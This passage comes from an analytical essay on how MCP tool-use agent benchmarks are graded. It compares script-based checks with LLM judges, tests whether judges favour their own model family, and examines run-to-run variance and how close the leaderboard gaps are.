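| Only trials of new ways to beat resistance | Only after someone defines "new" |
| The ten latest reports of serious side effects of vemurafenib in melanoma | Yes, if the script can query the US regulator's database |
| Real paper identifiers and trial numbers | Yes |
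| The five most influential papers of the past year on this resistance | Only after someone defines "influential" |
| Functional annotations that explain the mutation's effect on the protein | Partly, because a script can find the annotations but can't assess the explanation |
| The key molecular mechanisms of resistance | No |

The obvious way to measure influence is to count citations, but the author would still have to choose a citation database, a date, and a rule for which papers are about this kind of resistance. The author would also have to choose between total citations and citations per month, which can produce different lists because a paper from eleven months ago has had far longer to collect citations than one from last month. A script could then rank the papers, but it would reject an agent that made a different reasonable choice unless the request specified these choices.

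Checking identifiers catches invented references, but a real paper may not support the sentence that cites it. A correct number can also mislead. The V600E mutation usually arises in the tumour rather than being inherited, so it is common in melanomas but extremely rare in the general population. A script that checked the population frequency against a database would pass an answer that didn't explain this, and the user might conclude that the mutation hardly matters.

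An expert could partly remedy this by writing a list of claims about the mechanisms, such as that tumours can restore the blocked growth signal through mutations in other genes. But an answer could name every mechanism on the list and still confuse cause and effect, or present a rare mechanism as the usual one.

### A PDF on reading trends

The WeChat Reading task in LiveMCPBench asks for a "well-formatted" PDF that summarises current trends and includes a word cloud, saved under a particular name in a particular folder. A script can confirm that the file is in the folder, opens as a PDF, and contains text and an image.

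"Current trends" needs a definition, and the key points used by Mo and colleagues specify popular novels, bestsellers, new releases and genres. With that definition, a script could compare the titles in the PDF with the app's rankings on the same day. The key points also require the word cloud to show the most frequent words or themes in the top-ranked books, although a cloud of genres would fit the request equally well.

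The two remaining requirements are that the text summarises the trends instead of just listing books, and that the PDF is well formatted. A program can find some layout faults, such as text that runs off the page or Chinese characters that appear as empty boxes, but a page without these faults can still be ugly or hard to read.

LiveMCPEval's judge can't assess the layout properly either, because it doesn't receive the PDF itself. A better grader for this task would use both a script that opens the file and a judge that receives images of its pages.

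### A test for when a judge is needed

Scripts can check the requirements marked "yes" for one of two reasons. For some, a program can compute or look up the correct result, such as a driving time or a trial's status. Others have too many correct results to list, but a program can check whether a given result is one of them. For example, it can check that a seven-day trip plan starts and ends in Denver without a list of every possible trip.

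This suggests that a requirement needs a judge when nobody can list the correct results beforehand or write a procedure to compute them later, and no measurable property separates good results from bad ones. MCP-Universe's dynamic evaluators are examples of such procedures. By this standard, a sensible itinerary and a sound explanation of mechanisms both need a judge. A list of the five most influential papers needs one only until someone defines "influential".

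The test applies to each requirement separately, so a task that needs a judge for one of them can still use scripts for the rest. Whether a language model is good enough to be the judge depends on how well it agrees with people on the same kind of question, which the test doesn't show. Some tasks may need a human expert.

Mo and colleagues argue that checking answers is brittle for tasks such as summarising the day's news. A program can keep up with changing news by fetching today's headlines, but it can't decide which of them belong in a good summary.

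### Tasks that go to a judge to save work

MCP-Bench sends every task to its judge, including some that a script could grade. In one, a student has the expected returns of three assets and their covariance matrix, and wants several standard calculations, including the portfolio weights found by multiplying the inverse of the matrix by the returns.

The determinant, condition number and weights all have definite values. The determinant is about 0.00054, the condition number is about 4.4, and the weights are about 1.71, 1.15 and 0.33. The student expects the weights to sum to 1, but they sum to 3.19, so a helpful agent would point this out and offer rescaled weights of about 54%, 36% and 10%. A short script could check all of these numbers. A judge might help assess the explanation, but it has no advantage in checking the arithmetic.

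Another task asks for a series of medical calculations for a 60-year-old patient. Most of the results come from published formulas. For example, her body mass index is 29.4, and the rule named in the request gives an intravenous fluid rate of 120 ml per hour.

MCP-Bench probably uses a judge to save labor. MCPMark's 127 tasks took three to five expert hours each, or roughly 380 to 635 hours in total, though that includes designing and completing the tasks as well as writing the scripts. For MCP-Bench, o4-mini generated the 104 tasks, people inspected them, and a single judge prompt is used for all of them. Wang and colleagues don't report how long the inspection took, but it was probably much less work than writing 104 scripts.

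Bandi and colleagues argue that the work of writing tasks and verifiers by hand keeps script-graded benchmarks below 250 tasks, which they consider too few for robust comparisons. MCPMark, MCP-Universe and Toolathlon are all below that number, but so are MCP-Bench, LiveMCPBench and LiveMCP-101, which use judges. Writing scripts can't be the only obstacle, because good tasks take a lot of work to write however they are graded. For LiveMCPBench, three students proposed 300 tasks and three others checked them, and only 95 remained after validation and refinement.

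The best way to improve a benchmark depends on why it uses a judge. With more money or better script-writing models, developers could replace the judge with scripts for the portfolio calculations. For the Denver itinerary, they would do better to spend the money on the judge or on people to check its verdicts.

### How the grading method selects the tasks

Grading also affects which tasks a benchmark contains. MCPMark includes only tasks whose outcomes a program can check. In one of its Notion tasks, for example, the agent builds a weekend planner by querying tagged entries, and the tags presumably determine which entries belong in the plan. Luo and colleagues include route planning in MCP-Universe, but its evaluators check properties such as the number of cities and the type of each stop. Both benchmarks therefore test parts of trip planning, but not whether the agent can recognise a good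 trip.

The instructions for generating MCP-Bench tasks call for maximum complexity and a very large number of tool calls, but don't require that a program can check the result. The resulting requests can easily have a dozen requirements, and a script to check them all would be laborious to write. The instructions also require relative dates such as "the next seven days", so a stored answer would soon be out of date.

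Using a judge doesn't remove all restrictions on which servers a benchmark can include. Guo and colleagues began with 369 candidate servers for MCP-AgentBench, and three people spent seven days reducing them to 33. They kept only servers that were stable, worked mainly with text and stored no state between queries. Servers that store state would need resets between runs, and results in other media are hard to evaluate quantitatively.

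Excluding stored state rules out tasks like the hotel cancellation, which the benchmark's judge couldn't have confirmed from the final answer anyway. Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the 336 rejected servers failed each criterion, so the effect of that exclusion alone is unclear.

Mo and colleagues left out servers that need access keys so that other researchers could run LiveMCPBench easily. Leaving out such servers excludes many private accounts, whichever grader a benchmark uses.

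### Efficiency and grounding

Some benchmarks also grade how an agent worked. Programs can do much of this without a judge by counting turns, tool calls, money and time. In the MCPMark results from Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 cost an average of $9.18 per task and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1.99, although their pass@1 scores were similar, at 29.9% and 28.2%. On MCP-Atlas, o3 Pro took 194 seconds per task and passed 44.5% of tasks, while GLM-4.7 took 42 seconds and passed 58.1%.

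These comparisons work because each benchmark also reports how many tasks the agents completed. An agent may make few calls only because it stopped early. On MCP-Bench, GPT-5 made 79 calls per task and GPT-4o made 22, but GPT-5 also scored higher for task fulfilment (0.677 compared with 0.394). Some of its extra calls probably found information that GPT-4o missed.

A program can look for wasted calls by checking for repeated requests with the same tool and inputs. Wang and colleagues attribute 22.6% of the planning failures they found in GPT-5's single-server runs to redundant steps, including repeated calls for identical information. The program would need exceptions for sensible repeats, such as rereading a page after editing it.

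Another 14.0% of the failures involved missed opportunities to run calls in parallel. If a call used an identifier that an earlier call returned, the two had to run in order. Otherwise, they could often have run together, unless the agent needed the first result to decide whether to make the second call, such as searching for hotels only if the campgrounds were full. Recognising these exceptions may take judgement, but a program can check most of the other cases.

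Grounding, which is whether the tool results support the agent's claims, is harder to automate. But a program can search the full tool results for every trial number, price and distance in an answer, allowing for rounding and simple sums such as the total length of a route. This would enforce much of LiveMCPEval's rule that information must come from tools, without relying on a judge to notice each number. Such a check could be useful, since Mo and colleagues found hallucination in 9% of 814 tool calls by Claude Sonnet 4.

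Claims that combine or interpret sources still need a judge. For example, an agent might claim that a trial shows a drug combination delays resistance. The trial number may appear in the tool results even though the trial has only started recruiting, so a person or model has to read the trial record and decide whether it supports the claim.

### Should benchmark builders rewrite ungradable tasks?

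One objection is that a task nobody can grade objectively is badly specified, and its author should rewrite it. The Denver request could become: "Visit the three national parks in Colorado, Utah and Wyoming with the shortest drives from Denver. Spend two nights at each, drive for less than six hours a day, and save the plan as a table." A script could check almost all of these requirements.

However, the new task no longer tests whether the agent can decide how long to stay in each park or how much driving is too much, because the task's author has made those decisions. A high score would be useful evidence that the agent can follow a plan, but not that it can make one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in MCPMark and suggest adding tasks in which the user's intent is ambiguous.

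The objection is stronger when the vagueness is artificial. MCP-Bench uses o4-mini to rewrite its precise tasks, with instructions to remove lists and add expressions of uncertainty such as "maybe" and "not sure if". These instructions reflect their writers' assumptions about how people talk, and real users may be clearer about what they want. Researchers could measure the effect by giving agents both versions of each task and using the same scripts to grade the requirements that the two versions share. Wang and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

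Benchmark builders could also keep the vague request and let the agent ask questions. MCP-Bench allows only one message from the user, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. If a simulated user always replied that "influential" means most cited in a particular database, a script could grade the list of papers, and the agent would still have to notice the ambiguity. For the mechanisms of resistance, the user could say how long or technical the explanation should be, but a judge would still have to decide whether it is sound.

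## Does the grader change which models come out ahead?

MCPMark grades with scripts and MCP-Bench mostly with an LLM judge, and seven models appear in the 2025 results of both. Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues agree that GPT-5 is the best of the seven, but on little else:

| Model | MCPMark pass@1 | Rank | MCP-Bench overall score | Rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 (medium effort on MCPMark) | 52.56% | 1 | 0.749 | 1 |
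| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.15% | 2 | 0.681 | 5 |
| o3 | 25.39% | 3 | 0.715 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 21.85% | 4 | 0.629 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.75% | 5 | 0.690 | 4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.55% | 6 | 0.668 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.72% | 7 | 0.692 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The calculation uses the difference between each model's two ranks:

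```
differences    = 0, 3, 1, 3, 1, 0, 4
sum of squares = 0 + 9 + 1 + 9 + 1 + 0 + 16 = 36

correlation    = 1 - (6 × 36) / (7 × (7² - 1)) = 0.36
```

A correlation of 0.36 is low, but seven models are too few to measure it well. Two random rankings of seven models would agree at least this closely about one time in five. Removing just gpt-oss-120b, which is third on one benchmark and last on the other, raises the correlation to 0.60.

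Ranking the seven models by task fulfilment alone gives the same order as MCP-Bench's overall score, which also includes credit for valid tool calls. The mismatch therefore doesn't come from how the overall score is calculated.

### What else differs between the two benchmarks

MCPMark and MCP-Bench differ in more than their graders. MCPMark's tasks have detailed instructions and often require the agent to change something, while MCP-Bench's have vague instructions and mostly require it to find information. MCPMark allows the agent 100 turns. MCP-Bench allows it 20 rounds, gives it summaries of the tool results, and includes more than 100 irrelevant tools in the list it chooses from. Only MCP-Bench gives partial credit.

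Some of these differences can change how models rank even when the type of grader stays the same. MCPMark grades every task with scripts. Kimi K2 solved 47.62% of its PostgreSQL tasks and GLM-4.5 solved 14.29%, but on Notion tasks GLM-4.5 led by 21.43% to 8.04%. GLM-4.5 could have come out ahead overall if the benchmark had included more Notion tasks and fewer database tasks.

The agent software can matter as much as the grader. In LiveMCPBench, the agent searches a large collection of tools and normally receives the five best matches. When Mo and colleagues reduced this to one and kept the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate fell from 78.95% to 64.21%. That would have moved it from first place to second, behind Claude Opus 4, which scored 70.53% with five matches.

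Reasoning effort is another setting that can change a ranking. On MCPMark, GPT-5 mini solved 8.27% of tasks at low effort, well below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 30.32% at high effort, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.

If the type of grader were the main cause, benchmarks with LLM judges should agree with each other. LiveMCPBench and MCP-Bench don't agree about the three models that both of them and MCPMark tested:

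| Benchmark | Grader | Order |
|---|---|---|
| MCPMark | Scripts | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| MCP-Bench | Mostly a judge | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The two benchmarks with judges rank two of the three pairs of models differently, while each differs from MCPMark on only one pair. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that judges as a group favor different models than scripts do.

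### Three judges and the same answers

The effect of a judge is much easier to see when nothing else changes. Bandi and colleagues had three judges score the same MCP-Atlas answers from 20 models. The mean pass rate was 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge, 63.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.3% with GPT-5.4. These are the results for the six models that led under the Gemini judge, with each model's rank in brackets:

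| Model | Gemini judge | GPT judge | Claude judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Muse Spark | 82.2% (1) | 79.1% (1) | 79.6% (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% (2) | 75.1% (3) | 74.5% (5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.2% (3) | 75.8% (2) | 76.4% (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% (4) | 73.3% (4) | 74.8% (4) |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.6% (5) | 72.8% (5) | 75.2% (3) |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% (6) | 72.0% (6) | 71.9% (6) |

Each model's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points across the three judges. Much of this variation came from one judge giving every model a lower score than another did, which doesn't affect the models' order. The rank correlation between any two judges, over all 20 models, is at least 0.98.

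The order changes only when a judge is stricter with some models than with others. When the Claude judge replaced the Gemini judge, Claude Opus 4.7 dropped by 4.6 points and GLM-5.1 by 0.4. Opus 4.7 had been 3.5 points ahead of GLM-5.1 and ended up 0.7 behind. Bandi and colleagues conclude that small changes in rank near the top reflect uncertainty about the judge, not a difference in ability, which seems right.

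The pass mark affected the ranking more than the judge did. GPT-5.5 ranked sixth under all three judges when a pass required 75% of the claims, but it would have ranked second at 50%. GPT-5.4 ranked seventh at 50% and 75% and eleventh at 90%. Both models apparently gave many answers that were mostly right but incomplete. Partial credit may therefore explain some of the mismatch between MCPMark and MCP-Bench, although the effect on MCP-Atlas is far too small to explain the mismatch for gpt-oss-120b.

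### What LiveMCPBench's 0.88 measures

Mo and colleagues ranked 12 models on LiveMCPBench using the default judge, DeepSeek-V3, and again using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored the same runs. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau-b of 0.8837, which measures agreement between the two judges rather than agreement with people.

Tau-b looks at every pair of models and counts whether the two rankings put them in the same order. There are 66 pairs of 12 models. The judges agreed on the order of 60 and disagreed on 3, and each of the other 3 was a tie under one of the judges:

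```
tau-b = (60 - 3) / √((66 - 1) × (66 - 2)) = 0.88
```

The order is therefore nearly the same, but the judges differ considerably on how much better one model is than another. The Qwen judge's pass rates were 7.3 points lower on average. The drop was only 1 point for GPT-5 and almost 13 for GPT-4.1 mini, so GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 mini grew from 8 points to 20.

High agreement between judges also doesn't show that either is right, since both may accept the same false report.

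### Do judges favour their own family?

A judge might prefer answers from models made by the same company, perhaps because their wording is familiar. The MCP-Atlas results allow a test of this, since each judge comes from a company with several models on the list. The table shows the average pass rate for each company's models:

| Models tested | Gemini judge | GPT judge | Claude judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
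| Google (4) | 66.9% | 63.9% | 65.2% |
| OpenAI (6) | 60.8% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Anthropic (6) | 65.8% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Others (4) | 70.1% | 66.6% | 68.4% |

The Gemini judge gave Google's models 2.4 points more than the other two judges did on average, but it also gave everyone else's models 2.3 points more. It was lenient overall and favoured its own family by only 0.1 points. By the same method, the GPT judge favoured OpenAI's models by 0.2 points and the Claude judge marked Anthropic's models down by 0.5.

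The three judges were among the models tested, so each scored its own answers. None gave itself an advantage of more than 0.6 points.

These differences are too small to matter, but the test can't detect a preference that all three judges share, such as one for a particular style of answer. The test also used MCP-Atlas's narrow questions, which leave a judge less room for preferences than MCP-Bench's scores from 1 to 10.

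LiveMCPBench's judge makes a broader decision about the whole run, and the benchmark's results weakly suggest that each judge slightly favours its own model family. When Qwen2.5-72B replaced DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the two DeepSeek models lost 10.5 points each, the three Qwen models lost an average of 6.0, and the other seven lost an average of 7.0. Qwen2.5-72B itself rose from eighth place to sixth. But the losses among the seven unrelated models ranged from 1 to 13 points, so the differences between the groups could easily have another cause.

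The judge and the three best models on MCP-Bench are all OpenAI's, and the published scores can't show whether the judge is biased. Two of those three models did much worse on MCPMark, but the benchmarks differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the judge. Having Claude Sonnet 4 rescore the saved runs of all 20 models would settle most of the question, and it would cost far less than running the agents again.

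### Luck from one run to the next

Even with a perfect grader, an agent's score would vary between runs. GPT-5 solved 43 of MCPMark's 127 tasks on all four attempts, for a pass^4 of 33.86%. It failed another 40 every time and succeeded in about 54% of its attempts at the remaining 44.

If GPT-5 had an independent 54% chance of success on each attempt at those 44 tasks, its score from a single pass through the benchmark would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Wu and colleagues measured standard deviations of 1.3 points for GPT-5 and 2.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, though four runs are too few to estimate them precisely.

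Random variation between runs and the choice of judge can each move a score by a few points. Averaging four runs halves the effect of the random variation but doesn't change how strict the judge is.

Chance alone could explain some of the differences in the first table. Claude Sonnet 4 leads o3 by 2.8 points on MCPMark, and Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GLM-4.5 by 0.2. The differences also depend on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Kimi K2 span 6 points on pass@1 but have the same pass^4, 12.60%, because each solved 16 tasks on all four attempts.

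The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than either. A rough calculation from GPT-5's results gives a 95% margin of about plus or minus 7 points for its score on another 127 tasks of the same kind. Task choice adds less uncertainty to comparisons between models, since they all attempt the same tasks. GPT-5's 24-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is far too large to be due to luck.

### Gaps at the top of current leaderboards

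In late 2026, the best scores on MCP-Atlas are close together. Scale AI publishes them with 95% margins, which cover luck in the runs and the choice of tasks but not errors by the judge:

| Model | Pass rate | Points behind the leader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% ± 2.0 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% ± 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% ± 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8 | 84.5% ± 2.3 | 3.6 |
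| GLM 5.3 | 84.2% ± 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6% ± 2.3 | 4.5 |

The three-judge comparison gives an idea of how much a different judge might change these gaps. Among the seven best models in that study, replacing the Gemini judge with the Claude judge changed the gap between two models by 1.8 points on average and by 4.2 at most. The gaps between the top three are no larger than that and are within the margins for luck, so any of the three could be the best. Muse Spark 1.1 is probably better than Gemini 3.5 Flash, though the gap between them is not large.

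The scores may also be approaching the highest this grader allows. If the current judge rejects some correct paraphrases, as the judge in Zhang and colleagues' audit did, the leading models' scores could differ partly because some models' wording happens to be closer to the claims.

The list is also missing several strong models (GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5) that appear on Scale AI's leaderboards for other benchmarks.

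Older MCP-Atlas scores are not comparable with these. In Scale AI's earlier results, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62.3% of tasks and Gemini 3 Pro passed 54.1%. In April 2026, the company upgraded the judge, began retrying tool calls after temporary errors, and replaced the 20-turn limit with a limit of 100 tool calls. Opus 4.5 now scores 69.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 70.3%, so Opus's 8-point lead has disappeared. The new judge may have contributed, but a model that used to run out of turns would have gained from the new limit under any judge.

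MCPMark's current scores are harder to compare. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists seven models, led by Kimi K2.7 Code at 81.1%. All seven scores come from the models' developers, who may have used different agent software and settings. The leading score probably comes from MCPMark-Verified, the corrected edition. A model can score much higher on that edition than on the original, so a ranking that mixes the two could be badly wrong.

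Li and colleagues' 2025 results for Toolathlon are useful only as a baseline. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 38.6%, and the best open-weights model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, scored 20.1%, a gap of 20 of the 108 tasks. If 15% of DeepSeek's failures had been graded wrongly, as in Dong and colleagues' review of benchmarks outside MCP, and all of Claude's runs had been graded correctly, DeepSeek would gain about 13 tasks and still be behind.
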